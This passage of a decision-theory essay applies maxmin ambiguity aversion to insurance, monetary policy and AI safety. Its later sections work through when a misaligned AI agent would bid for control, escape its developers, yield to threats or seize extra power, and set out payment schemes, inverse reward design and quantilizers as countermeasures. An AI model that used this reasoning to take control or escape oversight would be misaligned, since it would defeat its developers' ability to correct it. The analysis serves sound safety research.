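The maxmin agent acts as if the chance of loss were 50 percent. This makes cutting the size of the loss more valuable, since the agent expects to benefit more often. Lowering the chance by ten points becomes less valuable, because the benefit is the same whatever the original chance but the payment hurts more. An agent that suffers the loss has only 20 left, so each unit it spent on prevention matters a great deal, and the maxmin agent gives this case more weight. Halving the chance removes 25 points from a 50 percent chance but only 15 from a 30 percent chance, and in this example the larger benefit outweighs the greater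 harm from the payment.

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, prove similar results for smooth ambiguity preferences, which average over models instead of taking a minimum. They assume that the ambiguity concerns the probability of one state. If that state is worse than the sure amount the agent would accept in place of all the other states, ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance. It also leads the agent to choose a lower deductible, the part of a loss that insurance doesn't cover.

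The result for self-protection needs more conditions. Ambiguity aversion lowers prevention if effort reduces every possible probability by the same amount, the state is bad enough, and people become less averse to risk as they grow richer. It also lowers prevention if more effort widens the range of possible probabilities. An agent might therefore spend too little on a new safety measure whose effect is hard to estimate, even if the measure would probably work.

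Snow (2011) finds the opposite in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*. Alary and colleagues explain that Snow assumes effort reduces every probability by the same proportion, as in the third row of the table. Under this assumption, ambiguity aversion raises prevention. The results differ because they assume prevention works in different ways, so neither is a general law. Alary and colleagues also warn that their insurance results can fail when the ambiguity is spread over several states.

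The theorems support the idea that ambiguity aversion encourages the grid agent to stockpile spare generators, which limit the size of a loss. They give less reason to expect the agent to do more maintenance or improve relations with the neighbours, which would make a loss less likely. A worst-case agent could end up with more generators and worse maintenance than an agent that trusted a central estimate.

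### Brainard's caution

A central bank must decide how much to change interest rates in response to bad news. In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that a policymaker who is unsure how well an instrument works should often use it less. Many central bankers have treated this as a general argument for caution.

Suppose a policymaker must close a gap of 10 with an instrument whose effect per unit is either 0.5 or 1.5. The loss is the square of the remaining gap, so overshooting by 5 is as bad as falling short by 5.

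| Setting | Loss if the effect is 0.5 | Loss if the effect is 1.5 | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 4 | 20 | 36 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A Bayesian who gives the two effects equal probability chooses 8, which has the lowest average loss of any setting. Brainard's general formula for the best setting *r*, as Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, presents it, is

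$$r=\frac{x}{k+\sigma^2/k},$$

where *x* is the gap, *k* the average effect of one unit and σ² the variance of that effect. Here *k* is 1 and σ² is 0.25, which gives 8. The Bayesian accepts a shortfall on average because a larger setting makes the result more variable. Uncertainty about some outside shock wouldn't have this effect, since the policymaker's setting can't make that shock larger or smaller.

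The worst-case policymaker chooses 10, where the two losses are equal. This is a stronger response than the Bayesian one, but it is the same as a policymaker would choose if certain that the effect was 1. The worst-case rule therefore removes Brainard's caution but doesn't make policy more aggressive than it would be under that certainty.

The worst-case rule becomes more cautious than the Bayesian one if the instrument might backfire. With possible effects of −0.5 and 1.5, any nonzero setting could widen the gap, so the worst-case policymaker does nothing, whereas the Bayesian with equal weights chooses 4.

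Barlevy's *Policymaking under uncertainty* (2009) makes the general point that both the Bayesian and the worst-case approach can recommend gradual or aggressive action, depending on whether the environment makes it worse to do too much or too little. He gives a variant of Brainard's problem in which the worst-case policymaker also holds back, and argues that the aggressive policies in earlier work came from the models economists had chosen.

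### Interest-rate rules

Much of that earlier work concerns *Taylor rules*, which set the interest rate from inflation and the *output gap*, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without strain. Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, applied Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to a small model in which households and firms look ahead. The policymaker knows only a range for how strongly spending reacts to interest rates and a range for how quickly prices adjust. It wants stable inflation and output but dislikes large changes in interest rates.

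The robust Taylor rule generally responds more strongly to inflation and the output gap than the best rule without uncertainty. Giannoni explains that the rule has to work when outside shocks have unusually large effects on the economy, which makes stabilising inflation and output more important relative to keeping the interest rate steady. The policymaker also has no reason to wait and learn, because it commits to its rule at the start and never revises it as evidence arrives.

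Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, compared several kinds of uncertainty about a two-equation model of the American economy. The table shows how many percentage points each rule adds to the interest rate for each point of inflation above target and each point of the output gap. The first row is the rule John Taylor suggested in 1993.

| Rule | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
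|---|---|---|
| Taylor's suggestion | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Best rule if the model is correct | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Robust to errors in the model and bad shocks together | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Robust to changing errors anywhere in the model | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Robust to changing errors only in how interest rates affect output and output affects inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |

The third rule is the H-infinity rule, borrowed from engineering. If inflation is two points above target and the output gap is zero, it raises the interest rate by 12.8 points, compared with 5.4 under the best rule for a correct model. It responds strongly even when the data are noisy. With the largest measurement errors that Onatski and Stock tried, its response to inflation was between 4.6 and 5.9.

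The last two rules are less extreme. Onatski and Stock chose them to keep the economy stable under the largest errors that any rule of this form could withstand. When they instead assumed that the errors were linear and constant over time, the response to inflation fell below 2.71, towards the minimum needed for stability. In a simpler model, where the only uncertainty was how output affects inflation, the ordinary rules were as robust as possible.

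Onatski and Stock suggest why strong responses are common. A particularly bad case for a central bank is an economy that becomes unstable without intervention but hardly reacts to interest rates. A forceful rule gives the bank some control in that case, but it causes large swings if the original model was nearly right.

The results depend heavily on how plausible the worst case is. Onatski and Williams estimated the uncertainty in a small model of the US economy and concluded that earlier robust rules were probably so aggressive because economists had overstated the uncertainty about slow, long-lasting movements in the economy. Such movements also drive saving in Hansen and colleagues' model, so overstating the uncertainty there would make households save too much.

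Other work still favours restraint. *Monetary policy rules model uncertainty meets design limits* looks for rules that work across a large set of models. It recommends gentler responses to inflation and gives model uncertainty as a further reason for caution. However, Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020) argue in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* that Brainard's reasoning gives a central bank a "cautiousness bias". A weak response may look sensible if the bank takes private expectations as given, but those expectations also depend on how the bank usually responds.

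### From interest rates to artificial agents

An AI agent using the maxmin rule would face some similar choices. Buying spare parts might resemble saving in a safe bank, and trying an untested repair might resemble using a policy instrument that could backfire.

The economic agents have far fewer options than an AI agent might, however. The household divides its own income between years, and the central bank chooses two numbers in a formula. Neither can take other people's property, remove the limits on its authority or stop someone from replacing it. Onatski and Stock's strongest rule is drastic, but it uses the bank's normal instrument. It is therefore good evidence that a worst-case rule can favour drastic action, but little evidence about whether such a rule favours actions nobody has taken before.

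To test whether taking the minimum encourages an agent to seize resources, the saving model would need to include theft with a downside the household cares about, such as a risk of failure or punishment. The test could then compare how the household weighs that downside against the benefit when it uses the maxmin rule and when it trusts a single forecast. Without a downside, the household would steal in both cases, because its utility depends only on its own consumption.

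## A bid for control: ambiguity aversion compared with risk aversion

The saving models left out theft, so they can't show whether a worst-case rule would restrain an agent that could take what it wanted. Suppose a *misaligned* AI agent, one with goals its developers didn't intend, gets a chance to seize control from them. If it pursued its goals openly, the developers would modify it or shut it down. It therefore has little to lose from a failed bid for control, and even a modest chance of success might make the bid worthwhile.

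*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes paying such an agent for its work so that it has something to lose. The payment needed depends on the agent's attitude to risk. If its utility is proportional to its resources and it has a 50 percent chance of gaining everything, it will refuse any sure payment below half of everything. Nobody would want to pay that much, the payment might put the agent in a position to take the rest, and the agent might not believe the promise of payment.

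### A payment of 394 dollars

Thornley and MacAskill would therefore train the agent to be risk-averse in resources, so that it prefers 40 dollars for certain to an even chance of 100. The agent could still have any final goal. They recommend *constant absolute risk aversion*, which has the utility function

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}.$$

Here *w* is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how risk-averse it is. The paper's main example sets α to 0.01. Utility is 0 at zero wealth and never exceeds 1, so with this α, control of the whole universe is worth hardly more to the agent than 1,000 dollars.

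Suppose a bid for control has a 50 percent chance of success, and the agent thinks there is a 51 percent chance that the developers will keep their promise to pay *x* dollars. A failed bid or a broken promise leaves it with nothing. It cooperates if

$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x})>0.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x>100\ln 51\approx 393.$$

An offer of 394 dollars is enough. If the agent discounts future pay at 10 percent a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day. With a chance *p* of payment and a chance *s* of success, the offer must exceed

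$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{p-s}.$$

| Chance of success | Chance of payment | Offer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 50% | 50.1% | $622 |
| 50% | 50% | No offer is enough |

The agent's choice depends almost entirely on which of the two probabilities is higher. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful agent, nearly certain of success, would bid for control. They hope that earlier and weaker agents, which can't rule out that an apparent opportunity is a test, will accept payment for revealing their goals and helping to make later agents safe.

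α can vary widely. With an α of one millionth, the agent is almost risk-neutral about gambles of 1,000 dollars, but about 3.94 million dollars is still enough to make it cooperate. An agent that is too risk-averse prefers small thefts that are nearly certain to succeed. Given a choice between a 51 percent chance of 394 dollars and a 99 percent chance of stealing 10 dollars, it steals if α is above about 0.07.

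### When the odds are unclear

A real agent would probably not know that its chances were exactly 50 and 51 percent. To see what ambiguity aversion adds, we can set utility to 0 for ending up with nothing and 1 for either success or a sufficient payment. The table compares a maxmin agent with a Bayesian agent that uses the midpoint of each range.

| What the agent knows | Agent | Value of the bid | Value of cooperating | Choice |
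|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success 0.2–0.8, payment 0.51 | Maxmin | 0.2 | 0.51 | Cooperate |
| Success 0.2–0.8, payment 0.51 | Bayesian | 0.5 | 0.51 | Cooperate |
| Success 0.5, payment 0.2–0.9 | Maxmin | 0.5 | 0.2 | Bid for control |
| Success 0.5, payment 0.2–0.9 | Bayesian | 0.5 | 0.55 | Cooperate |

The Bayesian cooperates in both cases. The maxmin agent cooperates when the ambiguity concerns the bid, but makes the bid when the ambiguity concerns the payment. Ambiguity aversion favours the option whose odds the agent understands better, whether or not that option is cooperation.

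The two attitudes also have different effects on the smallest promised payment that would secure cooperation. The next table shows this payment for the same two cases. For the agents with linear utility, the payment is given as a share of everything the bid could win.

| Agent | Success 0.2–0.8, payment 0.51 | Success 0.5, payment 0.2–0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, linear utility | 98% of everything | 91% of everything |
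| Maxmin, linear utility | 39% of everything | No offer is enough |
| Bayesian, α = 0.01 | $393 | $240 |
| Maxmin, α = 0.01 | $50 | No offer is enough |

Ambiguity about success lowers the payment the agent would demand to give up its bid for control, but with linear utility that payment is still enormous. Even if the payment were certain, the agent would demand more than a fifth of everything, because its lowest estimate of the chance of success is 0.2. If its lowest estimate were one in a thousand, it would demand more than a thousandth of everything. Any sure payment would suffice only if the lowest estimate were zero. Risk aversion, by contrast, makes the payment small even when the chance of success is high and well known.

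An ambiguity-averse agent may also want to hedge. Suppose it has two models of its developers. If they are well organised, a bid succeeds with probability 0.2, and they pay the agent for cooperating with probability 0.9. If they are in disarray, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Bidding and cooperating each have a worst-case value of 0.2. An agent that bids with probability 7/13, about 54 percent, has an expected value of about 0.52 under either model, so a maxmin agent that can randomise prefers this to cooperating. A Bayesian agent that gives the models equal weight always cooperates, since cooperating is worth 0.55 on average and bidding only 0.5.

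### Which odds an agent would know better

There are reasons to expect the odds of payment to be clearer than the odds of a successful bid for control. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that developers make public commitments, set up legal arrangements, and build a long record of paying. The sums are small, so the agent can see that keeping the promise would cost developers little. If developers have kept five similar promises out of five, a standard 95 percent confidence calculation rules out any payment rate below 55 percent. The agent has no comparable record of successful bids for control, and it may not be able to tell a real opportunity from a test.

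But developers also control most of what the agent sees, so it has reason to doubt the record. Other people may make false offers. Payments due far in the future are also doubtful, since society may have changed greatly by then. This is a problem for Thornley and MacAskill's suggestion to pay for safety research only once someone can judge its quality. In their example, a payment due in five years needs to be about 633 dollars instead of 394. A maxmin agent that can't rule out a very low chance of payment after five years may refuse however large the payment is.

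Thornley and MacAskill warn that an agent trained on lotteries with stated odds might be risk-averse at a roulette table, where the odds are clear, but not when it considers a bid for control, where they are unclear. They suggest paying the agent during ordinary training and setting each payment so that the gain in utility is proportional to the reward. If one unit of reward raises utility by 0.1 and there is no discounting, the first unit earns the agent 10.54 dollars and the ninth earns 69.31. Whatever increases the agent's expected reward then also increases the expected utility of its pay, and the trainer doesn't need to know the agent's own estimates of the odds.

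This method averages over the true odds of each training task, so it rewards good estimates and gives the agent no reason to judge unclear options by their lowest value. A designer who wanted ambiguity aversion would have to train it separately. It is also uncertain whether the risk aversion would last. Thornley and MacAskill report that in their first experiments with language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. However, these experiments did not give the models real opportunities to take control.

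### Waiting for better odds

An agent that declines a bid for control today may make one later. A reader of the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published the proposal, asked whether risk aversion would remove "warning shots", failed attempts that alert people while they can still respond. The reply was that an agent paid to reveal its misalignment would give a similar warning without the damage. In another discussion, a critic doubted that evidence from a paid agent would be as convincing as a failed attempt. The critic seems right, but relying on failed attempts means accepting that some might succeed.

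Ambiguity aversion makes the delay longer. Suppose again that the probability of payment is 0.51, and that the agent's range for the probability of success extends 0.3 on either side of a central estimate. The Bayesian bids once the central estimate passes 0.51, whereas the maxmin agent waits until it passes 0.81. If the estimates are accurate, the maxmin agent's first attempt is much more likely to succeed than the Bayesian's.

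The maxmin agent has less reason to investigate its chances, however. Suppose the true chance of success is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the agent could find out which before deciding. It would make the bid if the chance were 0.8 and cooperate if it were 0.2. A Bayesian that gives the two possibilities equal weight values this plan at 0.655, compared with 0.51 for cooperating immediately. The maxmin agent values the plan at only 0.51, because in the worst case it learns that the chance is 0.2 and cooperates anyway. If investigating lowered its payoff even slightly or carried a small risk of discovery, the maxmin agent would not investigate. It would still make the bid if it learned by accident that the chance was 0.8.

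### Preventing a catastrophe

Risk aversion could itself give an agent a motive to seek control, because control might let it prevent disasters. Thornley and MacAskill examine an agent that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. Its utility is $1-e^{-0.01p}$, where *p* is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. A dollar buys one blue paperclip. A catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips has an independent 20 percent chance of happening, and only a successful bid for control would prevent it.

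With a 50 percent chance of success, the bid halves the risk of catastrophe to 10 percent. Cooperating leaves the risk at 20 percent, but in 51 percent of those cases the agent has 394 dollars to make 394 blue paperclips. Making them reduces the harm from the catastrophe by about 98 percent, because the utility function is so steep at large losses. The chance of a catastrophe without payment is 9.8 percent, slightly below the 10 percent risk under the bid, so the agent still cooperates. The difference is small, as in the original example, and a slightly higher chance of payment increases it.

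The argument depends on the agent being able to receive and spend its pay even if the catastrophe happens, and the probability of that is likely to be especially unclear. If it could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9, a maxmin agent assumes the worst case, 0.2, which gives a 16 percent chance of catastrophe without payment. It therefore prefers the bid for control, which lowers that chance to 10 percent. A Bayesian agent using the midpoint, 0.55, expects a 9 percent chance if it cooperates, so it does.

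The same concern can make an agent disobey. Thornley and MacAskill estimate that an agent just over 50 percent sure that it would have its pay if a catastrophe happened will follow instructions that roughly double the risk of one. An agent that is 90 percent sure will accept a tenfold increase. When the original risk is tiny, some useful instructions could raise it a thousandfold, and the agent would refuse them unless it was more than 99.9 percent sure of having its pay. For this reason, they advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the sole aim of maximising welfare. They think it fits better with an agent that aims to follow instructions within fixed limits.

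A related worry is that control would appeal to a risk-averse agent by making the distant future more predictable. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that this hardly affects how much pay the agent needs to forgo a bid. If a successful bid yields 1,000 paperclips, the agent needs enough pay for 392.95 paperclips when its other prospects have no further uncertainty, and for at most 393.18 however uncertain they are.

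### Would the agent keep its attitude?

A clever agent might reconsider preferring a 51 percent chance of 394 dollars to a 50 percent chance of the universe, because the preference looks foolish. Thornley and MacAskill answer that it is odd but not inconsistent. The agent maximises expected utility, so it satisfies the standard axioms, and no series of trades it would accept leaves it with a sure loss. Its attitude to risk also stays the same as it grows richer, because adding a fixed sum to every outcome multiplies each $e^{-\alpha w}$ by the same number.

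Many risk-averse agents would accept a long series of favourable bets although they refuse each one alone. This one wouldn't. If $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are the gains from independent bets, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\alpha(X_1+\dots+X_n)}\bigr]=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\alpha X_i}\bigr].$$

The agent refuses a bet when the bet's factor on the right-hand side is greater than 1. If every factor is greater than 1, so is the product, and the agent refuses the whole series. This matters for an AI system that runs as many copies, because the copies won't collectively accept a series of bets that each copy would refuse individually.

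A maxmin agent lacks this protection. Suppose the share of red balls in Ellsberg's unknown urn could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. If a winning bet pays 100 dollars, the agent values a bet on red at 40 dollars and would refuse to pay 45 for it, and the same is true of a bet on black. But a bet on red in one draw and a bet on black in another, with the first ball replaced in between, have a combined expected value of 100 dollars whatever the share of red balls, so the agent would pay 90 for the pair. Copies of the agent could therefore agree to take gambles together that each would refuse alone, if the gambles hedge one another.

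### Rival offers and threats

If small payments can steer an agent, other people might try to hire it away. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the agent cares more about an offer's credibility than its size. An agent that is 51 percent sure its developers will pay it 394 dollars turns down an outsider it trusts only 50 percent, even if the outsider offers the universe. But a maxmin agent would prefer the outsider if it knew that the outsider had a 50 percent chance of paying and knew only that the developers' chance was between 20 and 90 percent.

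Threats are harder to handle. In an online discussion of the proposal, a reader imagined an adversary who demands the agent's help in taking over and threatens to destroy everything the agent has if it refuses. Thornley replied that the developers can make a similar threat more credibly, since they can watch the agent closely and stop its pay. The adversary's message might also be a test.

He put the argument as a comparison of ratios. Let $e_r$ and $e_y$ be the chances that the adversary carries out the threat if the agent refuses and if it yields. Let $f_r$ and $f_y$ be the corresponding chances that the agent has no pay with which to soften the harm. The agent refuses if $e_r f_r<e_y f_y$, which is the same as

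$$\frac{e_r}{e_y}<\frac{f_y}{f_r}.$$

For example, the agent refuses if the threat is five times more likely to come true after a refusal, but the agent is ten times more likely to lack pay after yielding. The reader objected that some harms are too large for any payment to soften. For such harms, the ratio on the right is about 1, so the adversary only needs to make the harm somewhat more likely after a refusal, however unlikely it is overall. Thornley suggested that developers could pay extra for reports of threats, or make smaller threats of their own, but he wasn't sure they would find such threats ethically acceptable.

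Ambiguity can make a maxmin agent more or less likely to yield to a threat. Suppose refusing is worth 1 if the threat is empty and 0 if it is real, and the chance that it is real lies between 0 and 0.6. Yielding is worth a known 0.45, which accounts for the risk that the developers may catch the agent. A maxmin agent values refusing at 0.4, so it yields. A Bayesian agent that uses the midpoint probability of 0.3 values refusing at 0.7, so it refuses. But if the adversary might also break its word, so that yielding could be worth as little as 0.2, the maxmin agent refuses too.

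### The developer as a standing danger

The same reader argued that pay would soon be only a small part of the agent's motive. Once the agent has some wealth, a little more adds almost nothing to its utility, and it mainly wants to avoid losing what it has. The developers could take that wealth away on purpose, or lose it through human error, institutional decay or political change. An escape attempt carries a single risk of detection, while the risk of relying on the developers accumulates each year. At some point the agent would do better to escape and provide its own security.

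Thornley replied that the agent is in effect short-sighted. However much money it already has, it wants about 400 dollars more and cares about hardly anything beyond that. At 10 dollars a day, it will earn this in 40 days, very probably before the developers cause any disaster, and an escape attempt would put those earnings at risk.

This is a good reply if the agent spends its pay as it arrives and nobody can undo what it has bought. It is weaker for an agent with savings, because the utility function is much steeper for losses than for gains. If the agent has 1,000 dollars and no other income, losing it all would lower its utility more than 22,000 times as much as gaining another 400 dollars would raise it.

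Suppose the developers have a 1 percent chance each year of wiping out the agent's savings, and an escape attempt has a 5 percent chance of wiping them out. After a successful escape, the savings are safe. The risk from staying is about 0.1 percent over 40 days, so an agent that cares only about that period stays. The risk exceeds 5 percent over a little more than five years, so an agent that cares about keeping its savings for longer than that would try to escape.

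When the odds are unclear, the maxmin agent again favours the danger it understands better. If the yearly risk from the developers could be from 0.1 to 5 percent, the agent tries to escape when it plans more than a year ahead. If that risk is known to be 1 percent but the risk of a failed escape could be from 1 to 40 percent, the agent tries to escape only when it plans more than about fifty years ahead.

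## Which models the set contains, and why the answer turns on it

Whether the agent tries to escape depends on two ranges of probabilities, and a designer may have chosen both. To see how much such choices matter, suppose the grid agent can continue as usual, ask its operators what to do, or take over extra power stations without asking. The table gives the utility of each option under four models.

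| Option | Calm | Outage | Taking power backfires | Asking fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask | 8 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Take extra power | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

If the set contains only the calm and outage models, the three options have lowest values of 0, 3 and 6, so the maxmin agent takes the power. A Bayesian agent that gives the outage a 10 percent chance values the options at 9, 7.5 and 6.9, so it continues. It would take the power only if it gave the outage more than a one-in-three chance.

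If the set also contains the model in which taking power backfires, perhaps because the operators shut the agent down, the lowest values become 0, 3 and 0, so the maxmin agent asks.

This restraint weakens if the agent can choose at random and the model can't depend on the result. Suppose it takes the power with probability *t* and asks otherwise. Its expected utility is 3 + 3*t* in the outage and 8 − 8*t* if taking the power would backfire. The two are equal when *t* is 5/11, which guarantees 48/11, or about 4.4. Always asking guarantees only 3, so the agent takes the power almost half the time.

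If the set also contains a model in which asking fails, for example because an intruder intercepts the message, every option has a lowest value of 0. An agent that can't randomise then needs another rule to choose between them.

### Models that punish acting and models that punish waiting

The next table shows what a non-randomising agent chooses for every combination of the three dangers. The calm model is always in the set.

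| Dangers in the set | Lowest value of continuing | Asking | Taking power | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 7 | Continue |
| Asking fails | 10 | 0 | 7 | Continue |
| Backfire | 10 | 8 | 0 | Continue |
| Backfire, asking fails | 10 | 0 | 0 | Continue |
| Outage | 0 | 3 | 6 | Take power |
| Outage, asking fails | 0 | 0 | 6 | Take power |
| Outage, backfire | 0 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |

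The agent takes the power only if the set contains the outage model, in which doing nothing leads to a bad result, and does not contain the backfire model, in which taking power does. The argument for defensive acquisition has four premises, the last of which is that no other model gives an equally low result once the agent has the resources. Including the backfire model makes that premise false.

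A designer could remove an agent's motive for taking power by leaving out every model in which inaction does badly, but real electrical grids have outages, so the set would omit something that happens. The other approach is to include, for every new act, a model in which that act does badly, as Cohen and Hutter do with their zero-reward twins. If the set includes such a model for every act, even waiting and asking, then all the options have the same worst case and the rule can't choose between them.

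### Breaking ties

Policies with the same worst-case value can differ greatly under other models in the set. Abate and colleagues give an example in which an agent starts in a state without reward and wants to reach one with reward. It has two actions. The first succeeds with an unknown probability between 0 and ½, and the second is twice as likely to succeed. If the unknown probability is 0, neither action works, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0. If it is ½, always choosing the first action is worth 4.5 and always choosing the second is worth 6.2.

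They propose choosing a *best-effort* policy from among those with the highest worst-case value. A policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. In the example, only the policy that always chooses the second action qualifies. They prove that such a policy always exists for robust processes that are rectangular by state, and that finding one takes little more computing than ordinary robust value iteration.

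This rule doesn't settle the tie in the power-supply example. Continuing is better than the other options in the calm model but worse in the outage. Asking is better than taking power if taking power backfires but worse if asking fails. All three options therefore count as best-effort. Other tie-breaking rules give different answers.

| Rule for the set with all four models | Result |
|---|---|
| Best-effort | No decision |
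| Compare the second-lowest values | Continue |
| Compare the averages, with equal weights | Continue |
| Hand over when no option has a positive worst case | Ask |
| Randomise to raise the worst case | Take power 49%, ask 43%, continue 8% |

Cohen and Hutter use the rule of handing over to the mentor. The agent asks even though asking also has a worst case of 0, so the designers have in effect decided to trust the mentor more than the models justify. The randomising agent guarantees itself about 4.2 and is more likely to take power than to do anything else.

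A tie-break matters only when the scores are exactly equal. If taking power were worth 0.01 instead of 0 when it backfires, the plain maxmin agent would take the power whatever its tie-breaking rule. A designer who relies on ties for safety must therefore ensure the ties are exact, which is difficult with estimated values.

### How wide the set is

A designer could also shrink the set towards the calm model, as Gajdos and colleagues shrink their set towards its centre. An option's score is again a weighted average, with weight 1 − ε on its value in the calm model and ε on its lowest value across the original set.

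| Dangers allowed | Small ε | Large ε |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Continue, up to ε = 1/3 | Take power |
| Outage, backfire | Continue, up to ε = 2/5 | Ask |
| All three | Continue, for every ε below 1 | Tie at ε = 1 |

At ε = 0, the agent trusts the calm model completely and shows no caution. Widening the set makes it more cautious only in that it gives the listed dangers more weight, which leads it to take power in the first row and to ask in the second. In the last row, the scores are 10, 8 and 7 multiplied by 1 − ε, so the agent continues for every ε below 1. At ε = 1, all three scores are 0 and the agent has no preference, so one that handed over every tied decision would do nothing on its own.

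Very wide sets have done badly in practice. Cohen and Hutter mention early learning agents that planned for the lowest possible return, and a 2003 experiment in which Gaskett found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Gaskett's milder alternative assumed that the agent had some probability of taking the worst action instead of the best at each later step. Much like ε, that probability sets how much weight bad possibilities get.

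### Uncertainty about the goal

If a designer is less sure of what goal the agent should pursue than of how the world works, the ambiguity set can contain reward functions instead of models of the world. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the designer's real goal.

In their example, a designer tests a robot on maps of dirt and grass. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot is later used on maps with lava, which she never considered. Since the training maps had no lava, any reward for crossing lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The robot infers that crossing lava might be harmless or terrible. It samples several reward functions that fit the evidence and chooses the route ξ that solves

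$$\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w}\ w\cdot\phi(\xi),$$

where φ(ξ) lists the features of the route, such as the squares of each terrain, and *w* gives the reward for each feature.

On test maps with 5 percent lava, this robot avoided the lava much more reliably than one that optimized the reward as written, including when it had no label for lava, only 50 numerical readings for each square. The task was much harder when the designer based the reward on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier might label lava as the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

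Taking a minimum over reward functions raises a problem that doesn't arise with models of the world. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which action scores highest under it, but it can change which action has the best worst case. Suppose the grid agent can repair a line or wait, and it considers two reward functions.

| Action | Reward A | Reward B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 9 | 3 | 3 |
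| Wait | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Repair, measured from waiting | 7 | −1 | −1 |
| Wait, measured from waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original numbers, the agent repairs the line. If waiting is set to zero under both reward functions, the agent waits, even though neither function's ranking of the two actions has changed. It now chooses another action over waiting only if that action is better under every reward function. The zero point therefore determines what the agent does when it is in doubt. If the designer set taking control to zero instead, the agent would take control by default.

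Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three zero points. The first was the robot's starting position, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. The second was the average features of good behaviour on the training maps, and the third was a measure of how much reward the map offers in total. The second worked best in a preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

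They also compared taking the minimum over the sampled reward functions once for the whole route with taking it separately at every step. The second method is more pessimistic, like a rectangular set, but it was much more reliable when the sample was limited. To avoid every dangerous terrain with this method, the robot needs each terrain to be punished by at least one sampled function, but not all by the same one.

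### The best fraction of trusted behaviour

An adversary that can choose any reward function can make every action look terrible. A trusted policy gives the designer a way to limit it. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that this policy takes action *a*. Let *U*(*a*) be the utility the designer has written down, and let *c*(*a*) be a hidden cost that the designer left out. The agent knows only that the cost is never negative and that its average under the trusted policy is at most *k*. It chooses its own probabilities *S*(*a*) to solve

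$$\max_{S}\ \min_{\substack{c\ge 0\\ \mathbb{E}_D[c]\le k}}\ \mathbb{E}_S[U-c].$$

The solution takes three steps:

1. The adversary does the most harm by putting the whole cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor, *S*(*a*)/*D*(*a*). It can give this action a cost of *k*/*D*(*a*) and still keep the average under *D* at *k*. The agent's expected cost is then *k* times that largest factor.
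2. The adversary can put an unlimited cost on an action that the trusted policy never takes, so the agent avoids all such actions.
3. Call the largest factor 1/*q*. The agent gets the highest expected utility for a given *q* by ranking the actions by *U* and raising the probability of the best ones to *D*(*a*)/*q* until the probabilities add up to one.

The agent therefore samples from the best fraction *q* of the trusted policy's actions. If $Q_q$ is this distribution, its guarantee is

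$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U]-\frac{k}{q}.$$

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named such an agent a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced her proposal with the example of a system built to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking at random from a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but a strong optimiser with a flawed measure of quality might pick only bad apples.

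The best *q* depends on how much hidden cost the designer allows for. If the trusted policy has very many possible actions, with utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the guarantee is 1 − *q*/2 − *k*/*q*, which is highest at *q* = √(2*k*) when *k* is at most ½. With a *k* of 0.005, the agent samples from the top 10 percent and guarantees 0.9. With a *k* of 0.02, it samples from the top 20 percent and guarantees 0.8, compared with 0.48 for copying the trusted policy. The agent becomes an ordinary maximiser within the trusted policy's range of actions as *k* approaches zero, and it copies the trusted policy when *k* is ½ or more.

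Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, a quantilizer needs to choose at random, because the adversary could put the full loss on any action the agent was certain to take. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for an adversary whose own penalty rises steeply with the losses it imposes. The adversary's best choice leaves every action with the same net payoff, and the agent protects itself by randomising.

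*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee depends on the hidden part of the reward having an upper limit. Without that limit, a huge hidden bonus for one action could offset a huge loss for another, so the average under the trusted policy would no longer limit the loss. If bonuses and losses can both be unlimited, only an exact copy of the trusted policy has a guarantee. If only the losses have a limit, either copying or full optimisation gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer between the two does worse.

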